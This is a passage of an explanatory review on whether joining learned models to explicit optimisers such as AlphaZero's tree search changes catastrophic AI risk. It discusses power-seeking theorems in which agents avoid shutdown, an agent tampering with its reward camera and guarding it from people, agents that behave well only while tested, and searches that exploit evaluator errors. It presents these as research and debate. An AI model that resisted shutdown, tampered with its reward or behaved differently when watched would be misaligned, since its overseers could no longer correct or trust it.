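# Whether joining learned models to explicit optimisers changes catastrophic risk

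## What is a hybrid of a learned model and an explicit optimiser?

A hybrid system combines a learned model with an explicit optimiser, and the two work together while the system is in use. A learned model is a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from rules that someone wrote out. A network that labels photographs is one example. An explicit optimiser is an algorithm, written by programmers, that compares candidate options and returns the one that scores best on a stated objective, as a satellite navigation program does when it picks the quickest route. Using an optimiser only during training does not make a system a hybrid, because practically every neural network is trained that way.

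The best-known hybrid is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, a language model rewrites computer programs and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the versions that score well. Some robots choose their movements by using a learned model to predict what each possible movement would lead to. Such systems are relevant to an old worry in AI safety, that a machine searching hard for the best-scoring option may find one its makers would have hated. They are also relevant to the opposite hope, that people can inspect and limit a hand-written algorithm more easily than a neural network. Judging between the two requires some care with the word "optimiser", which has a broad meaning.

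### What makes a system an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential definition of an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents explicitly. A system that gets good results without such a search is not an optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, holds water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search; the optimiser is the person who looked through possible designs and chose a cap. Similarly, training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally optimises nothing itself. Planning algorithms are optimisers because they search through possible plans and pick those that do well, and so are the learning algorithms that adjust a network's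 weights.

Two systems can therefore behave identically while only one of them is an optimiser. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, contrast a chess network that proposes a move instantly with a chess program that explores a tree of continuations before moving. Even if both play the same move, only the tree-searching program clearly meets the definition. We can tell whether a hand-written algorithm is an optimiser by reading its code, but this is much harder to determine for a neural network. Training might in principle produce a network that runs its own search, a learned optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues call a "mesa-optimiser".

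The definition has a weakness, which they acknowledged in a footnote. They ultimately fear a system that pushes the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search gives a system enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but conceded that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient. It is doubtful that search is sufficient, because the route planner searches and nobody expects it to resist being switched off. Whether search is necessary is harder to judge. If a network could pursue a goal just as coherently without any search, then removing the explicit optimiser from a hybrid would improve safety less than the definition suggests.

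### Direct and amortised optimisation

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge, writing at the AI safety company Conjecture, brought two terms from statistics into this debate. Direct optimisation uses its computation on the problem at hand. A chess program optimises directly when it builds a tree of continuations for one move and picks the best move in that tree. Amortised optimisation does the work beforehand. Engineers collect many problems with good solutions and train a function to map problems to solutions. Solving a new problem then takes only a single pass through the function.

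Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, puts the idea formally. Write x for the situation, y for a candidate answer and f(y; x) for the cost of that answer in that situation. The ideal answer is

y\*(x) = the y that makes f(y; x) smallest.

For a robot, x might be the angles and speeds of its joints, y the torque to apply at each joint, and f the penalty for applying those torques. A direct optimiser solves the problem from scratch for every x, trying values of y and checking f. An amortised system uses a learned function, ŷ(x), trained on many situations to approximate y\*(x). It is called amortised because the computation spent on training is spread over many problems. In one example from Amos, solving a batch of 1,024 problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while the learned function reached solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds.

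There are intermediate cases. In Amos's terms, a fully amortised model has no access to the objective f after training, while a semi-amortised model still uses f, typically in repeated steps. For example, it might learn a good starting guess and then improve it with a few rounds of gradient descent. The difference matters for safety arguments because in a fully amortised system the objective has shaped the weights, but nobody can look it up or change it while the system runs.

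Almost all current machine learning is amortised, as Conjecture points out in its post. The results of direct and amortised optimisation diverge as computing power grows. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the true optimum of its objective, whereas an amortised one converges on the best summary of the solutions in its data. Millidge thinks this probably makes amortised systems safer. In practice, engineers who use direct optimisation nearly always add some amortisation. A learned policy gives the planner a decent starting point, and a learned value function lets it stop calculating sooner. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, works this way.

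### One move of AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a clear example of the combination. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Programmers supplied the rules, so the program can compute exactly what position follows from a move, and the network does not have to learn this.

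The explicit optimiser is Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) lists the four figures the search stores for each branch: how often it has taken the move, the total value found after it, the mean of those values, and the probability the network initially gave the move. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The search adds that position and gets its value from the network's estimate, or from the rules if the game has ended. It then uses that value to update the mean for each move along the path.

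A good deal depends on which branch a simulation follows. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, give the selection rule. In slightly lighter notation, the search takes the move a with the largest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the mean value found so far after move a, so it is higher for moves that have turned out well. P(a) is the network's initial probability for the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has taken it, N is the sum of those counts over all moves in the position, and c is a constant the designers set. The rest of the expression is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high initial probability and shrinks as the search takes a move more often.

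Suppose a position has only two moves and the search has already run 100 simulations through it. With invented figures, and c set to 1, the sums look like this:

| Move | P | n | Q | Exploration bonus | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.074 | 0.274 |
| B | 0.4 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.4 × 10 / 21 = 0.190 | 0.290 |

Move A has the better average, but the next simulation goes to B because the search has looked at B much less. Suppose that simulation reaches a bad position, valued at −0.3. B's mean drops from 0.10 to 0.08, its count rises to 21, and its sum falls to about 0.264. A's sum is still 0.274, so the following simulation goes to A.

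When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training, which used 800 simulations per move, it picked moves with probability proportional to their visits, to add variety. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) shows the search at work on one position from a game against Stockfish, a champion conventional chess program, in snapshots from a hundred simulations to a million. AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 and eventually pushed one to d5. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, yet in 1,000 games it won 155 and lost 6. The network's move probabilities presumably made up for much of the difference in speed by steering the search towards promising lines.

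As a search runs longer, it relies less on the learned policy and more on the learned evaluator, the part of a system that scores candidates. Grill and colleagues show that the influence of the network's initial probabilities fades roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations, so a long search depends more on the values it has gathered. Those values are also the network's estimates, except where a line reaches the end of the game. Averaging them offers some protection against error. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large branch, whereas the alpha-beta search in conventional chess programs carries the largest error up to the root.

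DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the program's games and to match the move probabilities that its searches produced. This amortises the search, since what once took 800 simulations to find becomes part of the network's first guess, and the next search starts from there.

### The main designs

Few problems outside games come with exact rules. Without them, a planner (an optimiser whose candidates are sequences of actions) needs a world model to predict what will follow from each action, and engineers usually have to train one. *LaLa-World* (2026) gives the example of moving a cup from the hand to a table without hitting nearby objects. The world model predicts the outcome of each candidate sequence, and the planner selects the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

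In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers at Meta did this with real robot arms. They trained the world model's action predictor on about 62 hours of robot video, then specified each task with a photograph of the desired result. The objective was the distance between the model's representations of the predicted scene and of the photograph. The planner reduced this distance using the cross-entropy method. It drew a batch of random actions, predicted the result of each, kept the best few, centred the next batch on those, and repeated. Choosing one action took 16 seconds, with ten rounds of 800 samples each. The arm then carried out the action, the camera took a new picture, and planning began again.

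Distance to a photograph is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what people want. The world model also stands in for the real world, and its accuracy depends on its training. Meta's team limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in the training data. They also found long plans hard, since prediction errors accumulate with every step while the number of possible plans grows exponentially. *LeWorldModel* (2026) still lists short horizons among its limitations, although results on distant goals are improving. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reports average success of 46.2% on four tasks with goals 100 steps away, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel.

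In another design, a language model writes the candidates, which are pieces of text, usually computer programs. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) divides such systems into three roles. A search algorithm picks earlier candidates to show the language model, the language model writes a new candidate from them, and an evaluator scores the result. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and uses the better ones to produce new ones. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), this all happens at run time, without training the language model on the target problem. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than fifty unsolved mathematics problems, and it beat the existing record on about one in five, according to *AgentDiscover*. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evolved programs were mostly search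 algorithms themselves, so one optimiser was producing others. Some evaluators are verifiers, which check a candidate against an exact rule, as a proof checker does. Others are learned or run a simulation.

A learned model can also just supply the inputs to a conventional solver. A delivery company might forecast tomorrow's orders with a neural network and pass the forecast to an ordinary routing algorithm. In *DexLatentWorld* (2026), a planner first chooses how a robot hand should move, using a world model that predicts the paths of particles. A least-squares solver then finds finger-joint angles, within fixed bounds, that reproduce the predicted motion. If the prediction is wrong, the solver will be solving the wrong problem, even if it works as specified.

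The optimiser's share of the work varies a lot. *LeFlow* (2026) only just counts as a hybrid, because a learned model generates whole plans and the explicit search is limited to a fixed number of trial runs in the world model to select among them.

### Reasoning models and other borderline cases

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", before it answers. Developers typically train one with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For instance, they may reward correct answers to mathematics problems. Such a model may try an approach, find a mistake, go back and try something else, which looks like search. Bengio and colleagues class reasoning through a chain of thought as explicit reasoning, and Conjecture describes it in a footnote to its post as a very basic kind of direct optimisation.

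A reasoning model can generate and compare alternatives, but no programmer wrote the procedure it uses to do so. The reward was used in training, and the model need not have any stated objective to score the alternatives against while it runs. It is therefore best classed as a learned model that may or may not contain a learned optimiser. It becomes part of a hybrid when somebody wraps it in a program that, for example, samples a hundred answers and returns the one an evaluator scores highest.

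Agents make the boundary between model and optimiser even less clear. In AgentDiscover, a coding agent (a language model that can write and run programs) decides which earlier attempts to revisit, whereas AlphaEvolve follows a fixed search rule. The agent can use the selection rule of a classical algorithm, combine several, or replace them. The evaluator stays fixed and runs on a server separate from the agent's workspace. So the objective is explicit and hand-written, while the search strategy comes from the learned model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report better scores at lower cost than frameworks with a prescribed search. If that pattern holds, hand-written search may be temporary in this line of work, and part of the safety question will be about how the learned model searches.

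### Catastrophic risk and the two comparisons

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether by accident or through misuse. Bengio and colleagues argue that likelihood and severity should be kept separate, because an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. Chess programs and robot arms that move cups pose no such danger. The risk depends on how the same designs would behave with far more capable models and with objectives that concern the wider world.

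Whether an optimiser raises or lowers this risk depends on what one compares the hybrid with. One comparison is between the same learned model with and without the optimiser. LeWAM allows this because the same trained network can be used to act directly or to plan. When acting directly, the system samples a short sequence of actions and carries out the first few. When planning, it samples many longer sequences, predicts where each leads, refines them all by gradient descent on the distance to the goal, and carries out the start of the best one. A developer deciding whether to add search to an existing model faces this comparison. Its drawback is that search may also make the system more capable, and a more capable system can be more dangerous for reasons unrelated to how it is built.

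The other comparison is between a system that reaches its answers through an explicit optimiser and an equally capable system that has none. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) built something close to such a pair in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*. They replaced LeWorldModel's planner with a small network trained to map the current state, the goal and the remaining time directly to the next action. They concluded that much of what planners had computed at run time was already present in the model's representation. When ability is equal, any difference in risk must come from structure, such as whether engineers can read the objective and cap the search budget, or how far the system's behaviour can depart from its training data. Someone choosing between two ways to build the same product needs this comparison.

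Adding search to a given model might raise the risk by making it more capable, even if the hybrid would be the safer of two equally capable systems. The reverse is also possible. Equal capability has to be defined, since two systems can score the same on a benchmark but differently on other tasks. A direct optimiser can also search further if given ten times the computation, which a fully amortised system can't do. The two can therefore be called equally capable only for a stated set of tasks and a stated computation budget.

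## Why are systems that choose by optimising considered hazardous?

The usual worry about optimisers applies even when their objectives are harmless. A great many objectives are easier to achieve with more money, computing power and time, so a system that picks actions by their results will often pick ones that secure these things. A goal that a system pursues because it helps with other goals is called an instrumental goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have such goals. He called them "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them.

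In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals (the things it pursues for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. His orthogonality thesis adds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If so, high intelligence does not guarantee that a machine will have decent aims.

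Bostrom's example is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It ranks plans by how many digits they yield. It would produce fewer digits if somebody switched it off or rewrote its goal, so it has a reason to avoid both, even though survival is not one of its final goals. More hardware and energy would yield more digits, however much it already had. People could switch the machine off, and they also consist of matter it could use. If it ever predicts more digits from getting rid of people than from cooperating with them, its highest-ranked plan will be to get rid of them.

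Bostrom qualified this argument in many ways. Software that can copy itself need not protect any particular machine. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence. An agent that lacks cheap technology, or has rivals as strong as itself, may find that grabbing resources isn't worthwhile. The argument is strongest for a very capable system that faces no serious opposition.

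### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions move it between a finite set of states, each with a reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. They asked what optimal policies do under most reward functions.

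For example, suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, and the right branch leads to a hall with doors to three others. Once the agent enters an end state it stays there, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. If each end state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, each of the four is equally likely to be the best. Three of them are on the right, so an optimal agent goes right three times in four, even though it gets no reward for having options.

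Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the maximum total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, the left branch has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw, and the hall on the right has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

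The result doesn't depend on the rewards being uniform. Any four different numbers, say 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The 10 lands on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. For any assignment that favours the left, swapping the left reward with one on the right produces an assignment that favours the right. This swapping argument is central to the proofs, and "most reward functions" means most of the ways of rearranging a given function's rewards among the end states.

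The result matters for safety because it applies to shutdown. Models usually represent shutdown as an end state, like the single state on the left, while staying on leaves many possible futures. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, a policy that maximises average reward avoids shutdown in such models. They illustrated this with Pac-Man. If the game's rules stay the same but its usual score is replaced, most possible reward functions still make it best to dodge the ghost.

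The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes fully. Even there, gaining power is not always optimal. In a counterexample from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time because going for power is a detour. The definition of power also concerns the agent's own options, and Turner and colleagues noted that they had no formal account of when gaining power in this sense takes it away from others.

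### Objectives that can be swapped

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the theorem's argument does not depend on optimality, which matters because no real system is optimal. The argument needs a decision rule that people can point at different targets by changing some setting, which could be a reward function or almost anything else.

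A rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if changing its setting can switch its choice from A to B. If every setting that produces A has n distinct rearrangements that produce B, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the example of the fork, n is 3. A retargetable rule need not maximise anything. For example, a rule might make Pac-Man run into the ghost when a dial is set to 1 and escape when it is set to any number from 2 to 6, so that five of the six settings keep him alive. A rule that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

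Ability matters because a weak system can't reach many targets. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the early game-playing algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably learn to reach many combinations of rooms and treasures, most of them outside the first room. Turner and Tadepalli expect sufficiently powerful planning algorithms to be retargetable in the same way. They speculate that algorithms often impress us because we can aim them at many outcomes.

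Some hybrids are easier to retarget than others. Meta's robot planner, V-JEPA 2, takes its objective from a photograph, so a user can retarget it by supplying a different picture. AlphaZero is harder to retarget. Programmers could redefine winning in a line of code, but the network's value estimates would still predict the old kind of win until they retrained the network. A fully amortised system may have no objective to swap after training. Its training procedure is still retargetable, however, since engineers could have trained it on other rewards, and much of Turner and Tadepalli's analysis concerns training procedures. Removing the explicit optimiser from a hybrid therefore mostly shifts the choice of objective from use to training, and doesn't remove the tendency they describe.

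A swappable objective changes who decides what a planner pursues. If thousands of customers each give the same capable planner their own objective, the share of objectives that favour staying switched on becomes a rough forecast of how often the problem will occur, as well as a measure of our ignorance about one machine. The forecast is rough because customers don't choose objectives by randomly reassigning rewards among outcomes. It also requires that the planner be able to bring about outcomes in which it stays on. A planner that can be directed to produce any arrangement of cups on a table is very retargetable, but none of those arrangements involves preventing its own shutdown.

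### Do random rewards tell us anything about real systems?

Designers do not pick reward functions at random, and Turner and colleagues conceded that designers usually try to specify a good one. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that if the theorems assume nothing about the designers, they establish at most that designers should use some judgement. A fixed agent also has no reason to care what it would have done under shuffled rewards, since it acts on the ones it has.

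Thorstad's most telling example replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sensible agent might see that these states are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Or it might really go to Dreamland, in which case providing one would be an easy fix. Either way, the three-in-four figure depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. This is less of a problem for Bostrom's informal argument, which rests on the claim that staying switched on helps an agent achieve a particular goal, such as calculating pi.

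In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) replied to the objection about random rewards by accounting for training. They considered all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training and assumed that it learns one of them, which limits the uncertainty to the parts of the objective that training left open. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation.

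If a hybrid's programmers wrote its entire objective by hand and its world model is exact, as in chess, neither is random, and one can check directly whether the objective favours staying switched on. If the evaluator is learned, its training data do little to determine how it will score unfamiliar outcomes, and the search may explore exactly those outcomes. It may also find outcomes that the evaluator mistakenly scores well.

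In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the random goals for the sake of argument and still finds most of Bostrom's list unsupported. Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires assign each possible world a value at random, independently of the others, and asks what decision theory predicts Sia will do. Between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or several stages, Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later and, in many cases, acts that preserve its present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

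Gallow illustrates the bias towards later choices with a similar fork, in which Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. Since most of the prizes come later, it will probably wait. The same bias can lead Sia to risk its survival. Suppose that it can end the game by choosing certain survival, or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. The biases can also conflict. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow replied to commenters on the draft that early acts which open up more plans may also be less predictable, and that it was unclear which effect would be stronger.

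I find the roulette case less damaging than it first appears, since it depends on an artificial rule that survival ends the game.

In most situations an agent that survives has more choices ahead of it. The result about pairs of acts is also compatible with more convergence than it seems to be, because any two complete plans may be equally likely to beat each other even when nearly all of the best plans start with the same step, such as getting a better computer. Real goals also tend to value similar worlds similarly, which Gallow's independence assumption rules out.

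In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two camps. Tarsney defines a precise sense in which power is a convergent instrumental goal, but many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants, so this convergence often helps little in predicting what an agent will do. It helps more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

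### From useful to catastrophic

Showing that power is useful doesn't show that a machine would take it from us. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims: that certain things would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue those things, and that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI system might likewise have several values that limit how far it pursues any one of them. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

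This reply works better for a learned model on its own than for one attached to an explicit optimiser. The optimiser compares options only by their scores. If it scores plans by the number of days until a cure, the suffering of the test subjects doesn't affect its choice, even if the language model that proposed the plans could explain why it should. The model's moral understanding affects the choice only if it shapes the list of candidates or enters the score. Designers can put moral values into the score. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues similarly that planners are ruthless by default. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), expects systems that plan strategically towards problematic objectives to have incentives to seek power by default, but says that training these out might not be so hard for people who are actually trying.

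### Must a capable system maximise anything?

Gallow and Tarsney both assume that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it gives every outcome a number and picks the act with the highest average, weighted by probability. One traditional defence of this assumption is the coherence argument. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and keep returning to the same option, poorer each time. Training should remove behaviour that wastes resources like this, so sufficiently trained systems should behave like maximisers.

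Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the coherence argument proves too little. A robot that twitches forever also maximises a utility function, one that gives the top score to histories in which it twitches, so being a maximiser in that sense implies nothing about seeking resources. Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can avoid sure losses without ranking some options against each other, even as equal, which an expected utility maximiser must do. It only has to avoid choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Tarsney is also sceptical of the coherence argument and treats maximisation as a substantive assumption. Bostrom had pointed out earlier that an agent has little reason to make its beliefs coherent if it doesn't expect to meet bookmakers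 who would exploit the inconsistencies.

These doubts seem well founded, but they do little to reassure us about hybrids. Programmers write an explicit optimiser to maximise its score, so we don't need a theorem to show that it does, or at least tries to. The dispute matters more for learned models used without an optimiser. If such a model can be very capable without maximising anything, leaving out the optimiser may give us a different and perhaps safer kind of system, though we gain less if training produces maximisers anyway. Tarsney also expects people to build increasingly agentic systems because they are useful, whatever rationality requires.

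### What separates a dangerous optimiser from a route-finder

A route-finder is an excellent optimiser, but it is not considered hazardous. It minimises the travel time between two points on a map. Its model of the world includes roads and traffic, but not its programmers or an off switch. It can only output a list of roads, and nothing that happens after arrival affects the score. A million times more computing power would only make it return the same route sooner.

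A planner might be built to maximise the number of parcels a delivery company handles over the next ten years, with a model that covers the staff, the competitors and the managers who can suspend it, and the ability to send messages, spend money and run programs. Such a planner can represent and carry out a plan that makes suspension harder, and that plan may well score higher. Four features create this risk: an objective about the wider world, a model that includes the planner's overseers, a broad set of actions and a long horizon. If the model left out the overseers, the planner couldn't plan around them, although it might still do harm by accident. If its actions were narrow, it might predict the suspension but couldn't do anything about it. If only today's parcels counted, a suspension next month wouldn't affect its score.

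*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds a reason to worry about the second feature. A system with broad, misaligned goals that could predict its supervisors would behave well throughout training, because it would expect them to penalise bad behaviour. Its good record would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave later.

A modest objective doesn't always keep an agent from acquiring resources. Gallow points out that an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for advanced technology, because acquiring it would delay the milk. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount them, since each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. Its objective doesn't penalise delay, as the milk agent's does. An upper limit on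 the objective therefore isn't enough if further action carries no penalty and the agent can never be quite certain that it has succeeded.

### Long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne combine several of these conditions in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays how well the world is going as a number, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience is equally consistent with reward depending on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. A capable agent could test these two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If that worked, it could get full reward regardless of the state of the world. Over a long horizon, its best plan would then be to secure the camera against anyone who might interfere,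 and it could always use more energy and resources to make itself a little safer.

The conclusion depends on some strong assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and plan rationally when it is uncertain. It must have no strong built-in bias towards the interpretation its designers intended, and must lose little by experimenting. It must also have a wide enough range of actions to make such an intervention possible, and be able to beat the people who try to stop it. Cohen and colleagues thought most of these assumptions were contestable but likely to hold for sufficiently advanced agents of the relevant kind. They also discussed designs that might escape the argument, including agents that imitate people or plan only for the near future.

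Cohen returned to the subject with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long horizon. Their main argument is that a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to behave well until a test is over if it can tell that it is being tested, and may have a real opportunity to do harm if the test is realistic enough to fool it. They conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

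Limiting the number of steps an explicit planner searches, which is a setting in its code, doesn't necessarily keep it out of this category, because its horizon can extend beyond its search depth. AlphaZero, for example, may search only some moves ahead, but its network scores each position by the expected result of the whole game. Similarly, a planner that searches ten steps can pursue an aim ten years away if its evaluator has learned to estimate progress towards it.

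## How does a search exploit errors in a learned model or evaluator?

Any learned evaluator makes mistakes, and a search returns whichever candidate the evaluator scores highest. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so the winner of a large search is more likely to be overrated than a candidate picked at random. This happens because the search selects for high scores, whether or not the system intends to cheat.

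### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a planner compares plans that are all worth 0, and its evaluator scores each plan at its true value plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the best-scoring of 10 plans will score about 1.5, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of 1,000,000 about 4.9. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse. People who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

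Usually some plans really are better than others. If true values also follow a standard normal distribution, independent of the errors, then half of the winner's score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When values and errors are normal and both average zero, the expected true value of a plan is its score multiplied by

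variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

| Plans compared | Best score if all plans are worth 0 | Best score if true values vary | Expected true value of that winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

This problem is mild because a longer search still finds better plans, and the plan with the highest score is still the best choice, even though it is worth less than its score. The inflated score does harm when someone compares it with something outside the search, such as the cost of carrying out the plan. If every plan costs 3 to carry out, the best of 1,000 plans appears to earn a profit of 1.6 but should be expected to lose 0.7.

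The problem gets worse if the evaluator is less reliable about some plans than others. Imagine 900 familiar plans, whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 100 unfamiliar ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. True values vary as before. The highest-scoring familiar plan will score about 3.6 and have a true value of about 2.9. The highest-scoring unfamiliar plan will score about 5.6 but have a true value of only about 1.1, and the search will usually choose it. Searching all 1,000 plans therefore tends to produce a worse choice than searching only the familiar ones. Learned evaluators are generally least reliable about candidates unlike their training data, so this example is closer to practice than the one with equal errors.

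### Errors with heavy tails

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. If the errors are normally distributed and of equal size, the measure only becomes less useful. It can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed.

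For instance, let true values be standard normal again, but let the chance of an error larger than x be 1/x³ for any x above 1. About one plan in a thousand will then score above 10 because of its error alone, while fewer than one in a billion billion has a true value above 9. Nearly all plans that score above 10 are therefore ordinary plans with very large errors, and their average true value is about 0.3. The average falls to about 0.03 for plans that score above 100. With normal errors, plans scoring above 10 would have an average true value of just over 5.

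Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. Write V for a candidate's true value and X for the error, so that the score is V + X. Their theorem needs four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible.
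- Large true values are much rarer than large errors. For some p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Then, as the required score rises, the expected true value of the candidates that reach it falls back to the average of all candidates, so a very hard search does no better than picking at random. If the error X instead has tails so light that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, and the true value V is still independent of X and has no upper limit, the expected true value of those candidates grows without limit.

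Even when errors are light-tailed, it matters whether they are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values are standard normal and the evaluator is exact except for plans worth between −1 and 1, where it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are unbiased and light-tailed, yet almost every extreme score belongs to a mediocre plan, because large errors are far more common than outstanding plans.

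They also proved that a common safeguard in training can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Developers who train a language model against a learned evaluator usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. The drift is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If scores under the original model are heavy-tailed, a trained model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no drift. It only has to produce extremely overrated answers slightly more often. For example, an answer that scores a million adds 1,000 to the average if it comes up once in every thousand answers. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore dangerous in training as well as in explicit search.

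### The founding experiment

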